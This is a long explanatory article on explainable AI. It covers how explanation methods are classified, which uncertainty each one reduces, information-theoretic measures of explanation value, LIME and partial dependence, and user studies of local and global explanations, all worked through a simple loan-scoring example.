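# How Explanations of AI Predictions Are Classified, and Which Uncertainty Each Kind Addresses

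## What a user of an AI prediction can be uncertain about

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules from human specialists, and it grew fast in the late 2010s, once neural networks that nobody could read line by line had spread into fields such as medicine and finance. Researchers have since produced hundreds of explanation methods and many rival ways of sorting them. Most of the methods and the experiments on them concern classifiers, which assign a table row, an image or a text to a category, and far less of the evidence comes from chatbots or agents.

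### Models, predictions and explanations

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a guess about something not yet known. The items in the description are called features, and the guess is called the prediction. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases with known answers, and someone then applies the rule to new cases.

Consider a lender whose model uses two features, an applicant's monthly income I and debt D, both in thousands of euros. The model first computes a score s:

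- s = I − D, when I is below 4
- s = I − 0.2D, when I is 4 or above

The estimated chance of repayment is p = 1/(1 + exp(2 − s)), where s is the applicant's score. It rises towards 1 as the score increases and equals 0.5 at s = 2. The lender approves the loan when p is at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 has a score of 1 and a p of 0.27, so the lender refuses the loan.

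Real models are rarely so small. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) uses a model that predicts deaths in a children's intensive care unit. It consists of 100 decision trees over 146 features, so no doctor could follow a prediction through it by eye.

An explanation is information, beyond the prediction itself, that helps a person understand the model or one of its outputs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation formally as a function that takes the features and the prediction and returns an object of a chosen kind, such as a set of scores, a rule or an example.

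Three kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. For the refused applicant, income adds 3 to the score and debt subtracts 2. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. *Fairwashing* (2019) distinguishes a global surrogate, such as a decision tree that approximates the whole model, from a local one, such as a linear formula that holds only near a single case. The formula s = I − D is a perfect local surrogate for the refused applicant but a bad one for anyone who earns €4,000 or more. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) adds that it should be the smallest such change. With a debt of 1 instead of 2, the applicant would have scored 2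 and received the loan.

Even the lender's two-line formula needs some explanation. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that linear regressions and decision trees, which people usually call readable, still need something to mediate between their internal state and a reader. In the lender's formula, for example, someone has to point out that the coefficient 0.2 means that above €4,000 a month, debt counts for a fifth of what it counts below.

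### Uncertainty about the model, and about the world

The refused applicant does not know how the lender arrived at 0.27. Publishing the formula would end that uncertainty completely. It would leave another one untouched, namely whether this applicant would in fact repay, and the programmer who wrote every coefficient shares it. The figure 0.27 is a statement about this second uncertainty: out of 100 such applicants, about 27 would pay the money back. (More data could shrink part of that uncertainty, and part of it is plain chance.)

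Writers on explanation use "uncertainty" for both, and do not always say which they mean. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) describe explaining as reducing the surprise that a prediction causes a particular user, and they give a formula for the reduction. The reduction depends on the prediction, the explanation and what the user already understands, but not on whether the prediction comes true.

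In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make a finer distinction between the true rule that links cases to outcomes, the model's own rule, and the model's error, meaning the cases on which the two rules disagree. They reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and could sort the quantitative measures of understanding into these three categories.

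Their main theoretical result is that explanations derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model's rule. These explanations can't improve the person's understanding of the true rule, or of where the model errs, unless the person brings some intuition about the task. Roughly, such an explanation draws only on the model and the case at hand, so it contains no new evidence about repayment. A loan officer who learns that debt lowered the score by 2 can tell that this is a mistake only with information the model lacks, such as that the applicant will pay off the debt next month.

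The experiments in the same paper are consistent with this account but do not prove it, as Chen and colleagues point out. Participants agreed with the machine's predictions more often when their intuitions were removed from the task. They also agreed more readily when an explanation matched their intuitions. In both cases, the prediction they agreed with could be right or wrong.

Which uncertainty matters most depends on the user. Loan officers mainly need to know the true rule, since their job is to lend to people who will repay. According to Chen and colleagues, applicants may care more about the model's rule and especially the model's errors, because an error is grounds for an appeal.

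An explanation can also resolve a user's uncertainty without being true, and researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that when a service robot's behaviour surprises someone, it may be better to give an explanation the person will understand or accept than the true one, provided that it plausibly accounts for what the robot does. Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must reflect the model's internal state at least past some threshold. The difference matters little if the robot only took a longer route around a building. For a loan refusal, the stricter view is surely right, because an applicant who pays off a debt in response to a made-up reason has spent money and may be refused again.

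### Where the uncertainty comes from

*A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025), presented at the European Conference on Information Systems, names four sources of uncertainty in decisions that people make with AI support: the data, the AI model, the explanation method and the human. The refused applicant could encounter all four.

Data uncertainty arises when, for example, the lender records an income of 3 but the true figure is 4. With the correct figure, the score is 3.6 and the chance of repayment is 0.83, so the loan is comfortably approved. The model is another source of uncertainty. With a debt of 2, an income of 3.99 gives a chance of repayment just under 0.5 and a refusal, while an income of 4 gives 0.83. An extra ten euros a month would not improve anyone's ability to repay that much. The jump comes from the form of the model, and better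 records of this applicant's income would not remove it.

The explanation method can introduce uncertainty even when the data and the model are sound. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes LIME, a popular method, as replacing the model near one case with a linear substitute. LIME fits the substitute to random variations of the case, so two runs can give the same applicant different weights. If some variations land above €4,000, the fit also reflects the smaller debt weight that applies there.

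In the scheme, human uncertainty covers people's doubts about their own judgement and knowledge, and the new doubts that come from working with an AI system, including doubts about how the system works inside. The applicant's confusion about the formula is therefore human uncertainty, while flaws in the data and the model add to the uncertainty about repayment.

A year later, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) published a fuller study, *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*. They searched two digital libraries and twelve leading journals and conferences, using separate search terms for each of the four sources of uncertainty and a general search on uncertainty. They found 923 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 144, reading the full texts left 52, and following citations backwards and forwards added 40, for a total of 92. Their main finding is that researchers mostly study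 the four sources in isolation. People who work on data quality rarely look at how bad data affects explanations, and few studies of model uncertainty cover how to convey it to a user.

Förster and colleagues fixed the four sources before they searched, so their review cannot show that four is the right number. Their finding that the sources are studied in isolation is harder to attribute to the search, because annotators could give a paper several labels and the general search supplied 281 of the 923 papers.

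Studying each source of uncertainty separately misses how they combine. In an example from the 2026 review, a feature attribution for a case far from anything in the training data may reproduce the model's logic accurately and still mislead about the world. Sometimes the combination helps the user. If the lender has the wrong income on file, a faithful explanation will show an income of 3, and the applicant can recognize the error and have it corrected. This works because the applicant has information that the model lacks, as Chen and colleagues' result requires.

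### The questions people ask

A more direct way to learn what users don't know is to collect their questions. Lim and Dey did this for context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to circumstances such as a person's location or activity. They sorted the questions into types: inputs, outputs, why, why not, how, what if, what else, certainty and control. In *Why these Explanations?* (2019), Lim, Yang and colleagues applied most of these types to machine learning in general. They define certainty explanations as those that tell users the application's level of confidence in its output, so that users can decide how much to trust it and whether to consider an alternative.

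Certainty has no category of its own in the best-known successor, the XAI question bank of Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*. They started from the explanation methods that already existed, worked out which questions each could answer, and borrowed from Lim and Dey where the types fitted. The result was nine categories:

- input, output and performance
- how (the model as a whole), why, why not and what if
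- how to be that (what would bring a different prediction) and how to still be this (what could change without altering it)

They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fit the nine categories. Many of the rest were specific to one product, but others covered topics the categories had missed, such as how the system changes over time. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) includes a later guide that puts information about the uncertainty of single predictions in the performance category.

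The practitioners repeatedly ranked performance last. They dismissed confidence scores in particular, because users could not tell what to do with them. But the practitioners were designers at one company speaking for their users, who may still care how sure a model is. When the 2021 project asked nine doctors and research nurses directly, one wanted background on the model so that she could judge when to rely on her own experience instead, which is a question about certainty even though she did not ask for a score.

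The categories also overlap in practice. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while using an image search system, and matched their remarks to the bank's questions. The researchers spent a good deal of time telling some questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark. They also added 11 questions. Explaining the model's reasoning would not answer several of these, such as who is responsible for the system.

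Other schemes classify the explanations themselves. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) sorts them by scope, method, format and data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) separates methods that fit one type of model from those that work on any. Barda and colleagues add who receives the explanation, why, when and where, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) includes the time a user has to read it. The schemes overlap a good deal. Combined with certainty, from Lim and Dey, and change, from the question bank, they give eight dimensions, and the refused applicant has a question under each.

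| Dimension | Usual values | What the refused applicant would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction scope | One prediction (local); the whole model (global) | Why did you refuse me? How do you score people in general? |
| Model view | Inputs and outputs only (black box); inner workings as well (white box) | Can I see the formula, or only try out different figures? |
| Outcome comparison | The outcome alone; this outcome rather than another | Why a refusal and not an approval? |
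| Explanation structure | Feature weights, rules, examples, concepts, text | Will I get numbers for income and debt, a rule, or the case of someone like me? |
| Confidence | No statement; a probability, a range or a verbal grade | How sure are you that I would not repay? |
| Time dimension | No account of time; order, duration or change over time | Would you have refused me last year, and will this answer still hold next month? |
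| Intended use | Debugging, auditing, deciding whether to accept advice, appealing | Can I use this to appeal, or to qualify next time? |
| Domain type | Kind of data (tables, images, text, time series); field (lending, medicine) | Which of my records did you use, and what does a lender have to disclose? |

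## Measuring how much uncertainty an explanation removes

The applicant may learn a great deal or nothing from an answer to one of their questions, depending on what they already know. Jung and Nardelli's formula measures how much they learn, using information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a message conveys.

### The value of an explanation in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out an unknown quantity. An applicant who thinks approval and refusal are equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and one who is 90% sure of approval has 0.47 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the average drop in the entropy of one when someone learns the other.

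Jung and Nardelli's model has four ingredients:

- x, the features of the case
- ŷ, the prediction, which the machine computes from x
- u, the user's own summary of the case, which also depends on x
- e, the explanation, a further quantity computed from x

The summary u represents what the user understands about the case before any explanation. It could be the guess of a simpler model that uses only the features the user expects to matter, or a single property such as the eye spacing in a photograph of a face. The value of the explanation is I(e; ŷ | u), the mutual information between the explanation and the prediction for someone who already knows u. The best explanation is the one in a permitted set with the highest value. Without restrictions on that set, the complete list of features would always be best.

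The value is easy to calculate when the features follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) and both ŷ and u are weighted sums of them. Entropy then depends only on variance, and the value in bits is

I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ (variance of ŷ given u / variance of ŷ given u and e)

Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 are independent with variance 1, that ŷ = 2x1 + x2 + 0.5x3, and that the user already knows x2. The remaining variance of ŷ is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Revealing x1 cuts it to 0.25, which removes ½ log₂ 17, or about 2.04, bits of uncertainty. Revealing x3 only cuts it to 4, which removes about 0.04 bits, and revealing x2 removes none because the user already knows it. The results differ for users who start out knowing a different feature.

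| User already knows | Value of learning x1 | Value of learning x2 | Value of learning x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.04 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.04 bits |
| x2 | 2.04 bits | 0 | 0.04 bits |
| x1 | 0 | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |

The best single feature to reveal is x1 for the first two users and x2 for the third. Prior knowledge can also make an explanation more valuable. Revealing x1 is worth twice as much to someone who knows x2, because x2 no longer adds uncertainty.

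### Finding the best explanation

The options can be compared by hand when there are three features, but the intensive care model in the previous section has 146, which form about 516 million sets of five. Jung and Nardelli therefore turn the search into a regression problem. They approximate ŷ by a multiple of u plus a weighted sum of a few features, and choose the features that give the smallest squared error. In the Gaussian case, the features that minimize this error are the ones that maximize the mutual information.

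Trying every set is still too slow, so they suggest the Lasso, a standard method that penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. It finds the right set in many cases, provided the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u.

The harder practical problem is collecting u, the user's summary, which the algorithm needs for every case in a sample. Jung and Nardelli's demonstration predicts the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. They simply assume that the user would think of the average brightness of those nearby pixels.

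*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis, Jung and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea while the model is still in training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on past cases. This method adds a penalty proportional to H(ŷ | u), the entropy of the predictions for someone who knows u. A heavier penalty makes the predictions easier for the user to anticipate but usually increases the errors. When the researchers predicted the day's highest temperature at a Finnish weather station from the day's lowest, the error fell as they loosened the limit on entropy, until the model reached the ordinary best fit.

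They also trained a decision tree to detect offensive tweets. Here u indicated whether a tweet contained any of the five words most common in offensive tweets, and the tree classified 92.9% of new tweets correctly. Without the accuracy of an unconstrained tree for comparison, we can't tell how much the constraint reduced accuracy. Again, no actual user supplied u. Oddly, a lender's model that refused every applicant would be perfectly explainable by this measure, because its predictions would have no entropy.

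### Explanations in words

Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, measure a text explanation by its relevance and informativeness, since it has no short list of features to count. Relevance is the mutual information between the explanation and the input, and informativeness is the mutual information between the explanation and the output. They tested both measures on pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations were either words people had highlighted or sentences ChatGPT wrote to justify the label.

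A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, from which relevance and informativeness are estimated. Relevance depends on how well a trained program can match explanations to their inputs, and informativeness depends on how much an explanation helps another program guess the label.

The results depend heavily on which language model is used for the conversion. The relevance of the same highlighted words was 3.41 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) with one model and 0.06 with another. With these two models, the estimated informativeness of ChatGPT's sentences was −0.002 and 0.032 nats. True mutual information can't be negative, and a three-way label can carry up to 1.10 nats. ChatGPT was given the label and wrote each sentence to support it, so a human reader could probably recover the label quite often. The low figures therefore more likely come from the estimation than from the texts.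 Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that the right type of information may matter as much as the amount.

The approach is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) calculates what share of the uncertainty about a model's behaviour the five strongest highlights remove, and finds consistent results when it uses the top three or nine instead. It makes this calculation without human readers as well.

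### Uncertainty about what?

Jung and Nardelli's formula measures uncertainty about the prediction, ŷ. But the applicant usually learns of the refusal before asking for reasons. By then no uncertainty about ŷ remains, so the formula gives every explanation a value of zero bits.

The formula also assumes that the user knows how predictions depend on features. To gain 2.04 bits from x1, a person has to know that the model doubles it. The refused applicant knows the income and the debt but not the rule. If u includes all the features, u determines ŷ, so the value is again zero.

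If explanations are useful to people who have seen the prediction, they must reduce uncertainty about something else. Jung and Nardelli do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. The natural repair is to name a target T and measure I(e; T | u, ŷ), treating the model's rule as one more unknown where the user doesn't know it. The target could be:

- the model's behaviour on other inputs (would a debt of 1 have been low enough?)
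- the reason an alternative failed (what stood between the applicant and an approval?)
- whether the prediction is correct (would this applicant in fact repay?)

An explanation can reduce uncertainty about one target but not another. Suppose the applicant thinks a debt of 1 would have been equally likely to bring approval or refusal. Seeing the lender's formula removes that 1 bit of uncertainty, but removes none about repayment. Later sections therefore state which target each dimension of explanation serves.

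### Value for decisions

When the target is the truth about the world, improvement in decisions is a more practical measure than bits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* values an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. It also proves that an explanation computed only from the features and the prediction adds nothing for someone who has both, knows how they relate to the truth and reasons perfectly, because that person could already have worked it out. Anyone who offers such an explanation therefore assumes that people reason imperfectly. This is a safe assumption, since a doctor can look at an X-ray and miss something that a highlighted patch would make obvious.

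The paper then reanalyses two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's unaided answers already reflected.

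Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, come closest to testing Jung and Nardelli's central idea on people, though their target is the true answer rather than the prediction. In their study, 421 participants guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers used earlier guesses by other people to calculate which features gave the model useful information that people's guesses lacked. They highlighted those features and added the highlights to explanations from SHAP, a popular feature attribution method.

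With the highlights, participants cut their error by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88 with SHAP alone and 5.96 with no explanation. The researchers had deliberately given the model an advantage by disguising two features so that only it could use them. With a second model that lacked those features, the highlights reduced error by 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all three conditions. Conditioning an explanation on what people know can therefore help, by about one point here, when the model can use information that they can't.

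Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people directly whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 53.8% of answers correctly with no explanation, 58.3% with an argument for the answer, and 60.4% with either arguments for and against it or the model's full reasoning.

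Palod and colleagues call the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh on the reasoning, given the tie, but how often participants accepted wrong answers supports their concern. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 55% with the reasoning, 58% with the one-sided argument and 47% with both sides. With 25 people per condition, each difference amounts to only a handful of answers.

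### Predicting the model's other answers

Researchers who study language models often test the first target. They show someone a question and the model's answer, then ask them to predict the model's answer to a changed question, once with an explanation and once without. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalizes this procedure. Since the predictor sees the original answer in both rounds, any gain from the explanation must concern the model's behaviour on other questions.

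In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with 28 people, using GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, so the participants' felt uncertainty fell much more than their actual uncertainty.

Many such studies use language models as the predictors, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses five. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution about using them in place of people. In their wider tests, which also covered explanations from two other models, explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people.

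### False explanations

Mutual information is never negative, so in Jung and Nardelli's model no explanation can leave a user worse off on average. This assumes an ideal user who knows how reliable each explanation is and discounts it accordingly, which real users often can't do. Some of Hong and Roth's participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Explanations can mislead language models too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped language models that were weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate.

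*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of false explanations in a tightly controlled experiment. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a heatmap over the part of each line that supposedly decided the class. Participants practised with feedback and then predicted the class of new lines without seeing the AI's answer, the situation Jung and Nardelli's formula describes. Different groups saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region.

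| Overlap with the right region | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who felt they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

At 85% overlap, accuracy was 62.5%, though it is unclear from the study whether that was a real drop from 69.0%. If errors fall equally on both classes, 69.0% corresponds to about 0.11 bits per line out of a possible 1, and 52.5% to about 0.002. Baer and colleagues do not make this conversion, and it uses average accuracy, which obscures large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. With the worst heatmaps, people learned practically nothing about the AI's decisions, yet more than a third felt they understood the AI.

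## Prediction scope: one decision or the whole model

Baer and colleagues gave participants local explanations of single lines, from which they had to draw a global conclusion about how the AI sorted lines in general. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe local explanations as covering why a system made a particular decision, and global explanations as covering how the system works. A very simple model can provide both, since anyone who has the lender's formula can work through a single application or see how the lender decides all of them.

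Some explanations cover more than one case but less than the whole model. A subgroup or cohort explanation might describe only applicants who earn less than €4,000. Another approach averages local attributions over many cases. For example, if a debt of 2 takes 2 points off the score of someone who earns 3 and 0.4 off the score of someone who earns 5, its average contribution across the two is −1.2. Concept explanations take something people can recognize in a single input, such as stripes in a photograph, and measure how much it matters whenever the model assigns a certain class, such as zebra.

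### A local method: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the local surrogate method mentioned earlier. It needs a case to explain, a model that someone can run many times, and a measure of distance between cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate random variations of the case.
2. Run the model on each variation and record the prediction.
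3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the case.
4. Find the simple formula that best matches the recorded predictions, with errors on nearby variations counting most.

Formally, LIME looks for the formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variations z, where f(z) is the model's prediction and g(z) is the simple formula's. The weight π(z) is typically exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original case and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of the formula, for example with its number of features. The result is a short list of features with a coefficient for each. Features with large coefficients are usually interpreted as important for that prediction, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes.

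Take the refused applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can explain the score instead of the probability, ignore the penalty and use only four variations, with an income of 3 or 5 and a debt of 1 or 3. The model gives the two low earners scores of 2 and 0, and the two high earners 4.8 and 4.4. The low earners are at a distance of 1 from the applicant and the high earners at about 2.2. The fitted effect of debt then depends on σ:

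| σ | Weight of a high earner relative to a low earner | Points lost per €1,000 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The correct figure for this applicant is 1. A narrow neighbourhood almost recovers it. A wide one lets in the high earners, and the result slides towards 0.6, the average of their 0.2 and the low earners' 1. In effect σ decides how local the explanation is, and an applicant who receives only the finished coefficient can't tell which σ produced it. (Random sampling adds a further instability, which a later section covers.)

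Ribeiro and colleagues also use LIME to explain whole models. They show the user a small set of representative cases, chosen so that the explanations together cover the important features without much repetition. This would not work well for the lender, because one low earner's explanation already covers both income and debt. Adding a high earner would not improve the coverage, so the selection could leave high earners out even though debt works differently for them.

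### A global method: partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To calculate it for debt, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to the same value, leaves the incomes as they are, runs the model on everyone and averages the scores. Repeating this for a range of debts gives a curve. For n applicants with incomes I₁ to Iₙ,

PD(D) = (1/n) Σ f(Iᵢ, D)

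The method needs the model and a set of cases, and it returns one curve per feature.

Suppose half the lender's applicants earn 3 and half earn 5. The curve is the average of 3 − D and 5 − 0.2D, which is 4 − 0.6D. An extra €1,000 of debt therefore lowers the score by 0.6 points on average, although no individual applicant's score falls by that amount.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, warn that when features interact, as income and debt do here, an average curve can hide differences in how the model treats people. They propose drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes, so an analyst who has computed one already has the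 other. For the lender, the ICE plot would show the two groups as separate lines, one steep and one shallow.

The figures 1 and 0.6 are both correct, but they measure different effects. The 1 is the effect of a smaller debt on the refused applicant's score at their present income. It doesn't show how the lender treats anyone else, or even how it would treat this applicant after a pay rise to €4,000. The 0.6 is how far the average score would fall if every applicant owed another €1,000, though any particular applicant's score could change by a different amount.

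Confusing them can be expensive. The refused applicant has a friend who earns 4 and owes 11. The friend scores 1.8, so the lender refuses this loan too. The applicant is 1 point short of approval and the friend is 0.2 points short. The table shows how much debt each person would pay off if they relied on each figure.

| Points per €1,000 of debt | The applicant would pay off | The friend would pay off |
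|---|---|---|
| 1 (local, for the applicant) | €1,000, which is right | €200, too little |
| 0.6 (global average) | €1,667, more than necessary | €333, too little |
| 0.2 (local, for the friend) | €5,000, more than the whole debt | €1,000, which is right |

A subgroup explanation would serve them both by giving the two figures and the income at which one replaces the other. That is easy for a model with a single threshold, but for the intensive care model with 146 features, someone would first have to find the groups.

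### Which kind helps people more

Little research had compared the benefits of local and global explanations when Mueller and colleagues reviewed the field. They cite one finding that local justification improved people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanation affected their final judgements of understanding.

In an experiment reported in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), eighty students played a patient with abdominal pain who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six simulated weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition, and switched to coeliac disease when the patient got worse. One group began with a tutorial on how MediBot makes diagnoses, which warned that the most likely diagnosis can be wrong. A second group received a weekly chart of how probable each disease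 was, with a text justifying the current diagnosis. The third group received no explanation.

The weekly justifications largely prevented the drop in satisfaction around the time MediBot changed its diagnosis, but the tutorial did not, even though it had prepared people for this change. At the end, both groups that received explanations agreed more strongly than the group without them that MediBot was eliminating diseases systematically and that they understood why it had changed its diagnosis.

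Alam and Mueller's pairwise comparisons do not support their claim that the tutorial produced a better overall understanding than the weekly justifications did. On both statements, the two groups differed by 0.1 on a five-point scale, which is far from statistically significant. The local explanations therefore improved satisfaction and self-rated understanding, while the global one improved only self-rated understanding. Alam and Mueller did not test whether the students could predict what MediBot would do next.

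*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) did include such tests. Their system recommended computer science papers. The local explanation listed two to four terms that led the system to recommend a paper, and the global one listed the 80 terms that mattered most for the whole feed of recommendations.

In their first study, 30 researchers had up to 15 minutes to improve a feed on a topic of their choice. Half used the local and global explanations one after the other, and half used both together. Those with both felt more able to say how the system should change (p = 0.015 compared with global alone, 0.030 compared with local alone). But the study included many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, and neither difference remained significant after correcting for this. The participants' comments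 are perhaps more useful. One noticed from the global list that the system was favouring a particular author and turned that term down. Another used a local explanation to learn why a surprising but relevant paper had appeared.

The second study gave another 30 researchers ready-made feeds. They had to spot the irrelevant papers among six recommendations and guess which of three further papers the system would rank last. None of the planned comparisons between local, global and combined explanations was significant. On one of the two feeds, people with both explanations took longer, but a follow-up study did not confirm an advantage for any condition.

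With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Radensky and colleagues also note that researchers can judge a paper's relevance from its title, without any explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar pattern across many studies. Global explanations helped when people had to judge predictions, such as an offender's risk of reoffending, from data whose link to the outcome was hard to see. They only added work when people could check a prediction by reading the text it was based on. Judging a loan application is more like the first kind of task, so the null results for paper recommendations are weak evidence about it.

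In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) studied trust by asking 196 people to play an entrepreneur choosing between image classifiers that read handwritten digits. Of these, 96 people saw only accuracy percentages. The other 100 also saw a map of the whole dataset, with each image marked as certain or uncertain, beside a few example images marked the same way. The map gave a global view of the classifier's uncertainty, and the examples gave a local view.

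People who saw the display put more trust in the classifier with fewer uncertain images, rating it 2.91 on average against 3.51 for the other, on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust. The two classifiers had the same stated accuracy, so the display influenced people's trust. When Newen and colleagues asked what people had based their judgment on, 36 named the amount of uncertainty on the map and 29 named the individual images. The researchers take this as a reason to offer both.

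That may be good advice, but the experiment can't establish it, because everyone in the second group saw the map and the examples together. The display also did no better than the percentages on satisfaction or trust. If anything, people mistrusted it more. Newen and colleagues call this result significant at p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Two recent papers suggest that scope alone has a small effect on how people rate explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to explanatory charts raised self-rated understanding by 0.36 points for local charts and 0.32 for global ones, and trust by 0.26 for both. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error. Participants rated its local explanations 4.63 on average for helping them understand, and its global graph 4.50.

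The gap was wider when participants judged whether the explanation was sufficient, at 4.38 against 3.75. The global graph showed which variables influenced which others but omitted the direction and size of the effects. One expert accepted the omission because "aggregated effects can be misleading", but still wanted some overall impression of direction. The lender likewise has to choose between publishing its 0.6, which people may then apply to themselves, and leaving them not knowing how much debt matters.

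### Conclusions that go beyond the scope

Ratings of this kind don't show whether people know what an explanation leaves out. The refused applicant might tell the friend that every €1,000 of debt lowers the score by a point, so paying off €200 will be enough. The explanation is accurate and the applicant has understood what it says, but has mistaken a local weight for a general rule. People who saw local attributions in a 2021 experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues also formed beliefs about the model's overall behaviour.

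Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for the opposite mistake as well, in which people read local facts into a global explanation. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall (global)
- the structure of the model itself (global)
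- a plot of how one person's prediction changes with two features (local)
- a counterfactual explanation for one person (local)

The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so a false explanation could not cause any misunderstanding. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them.

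Participants did well on the statements that the clearest explanations settled, with 85% correct for the plot and 68% for the bar chart. They did much worse at recognizing when an explanation did not settle a statement. Even for counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognized this for the second statement, and random guessing would have given 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. For the bar chart, those who did not recognize that the explanation left the statement unsettled were more confident than those who did.

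Xuan and colleagues describe the error with the bar chart as inferring local information from a global explanation, but the error is only partly about scope. The statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, and the chart showed the size of each feature's influence but not its direction. In one of the two models, a logistic regression, the direction is the same for everybody, so a plus or minus sign beside each bar would have shown whether the statement was true.

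In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how such mistakes arise and whether conversation can correct them. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw a local feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves, all for an applicant called Alex. All nine assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

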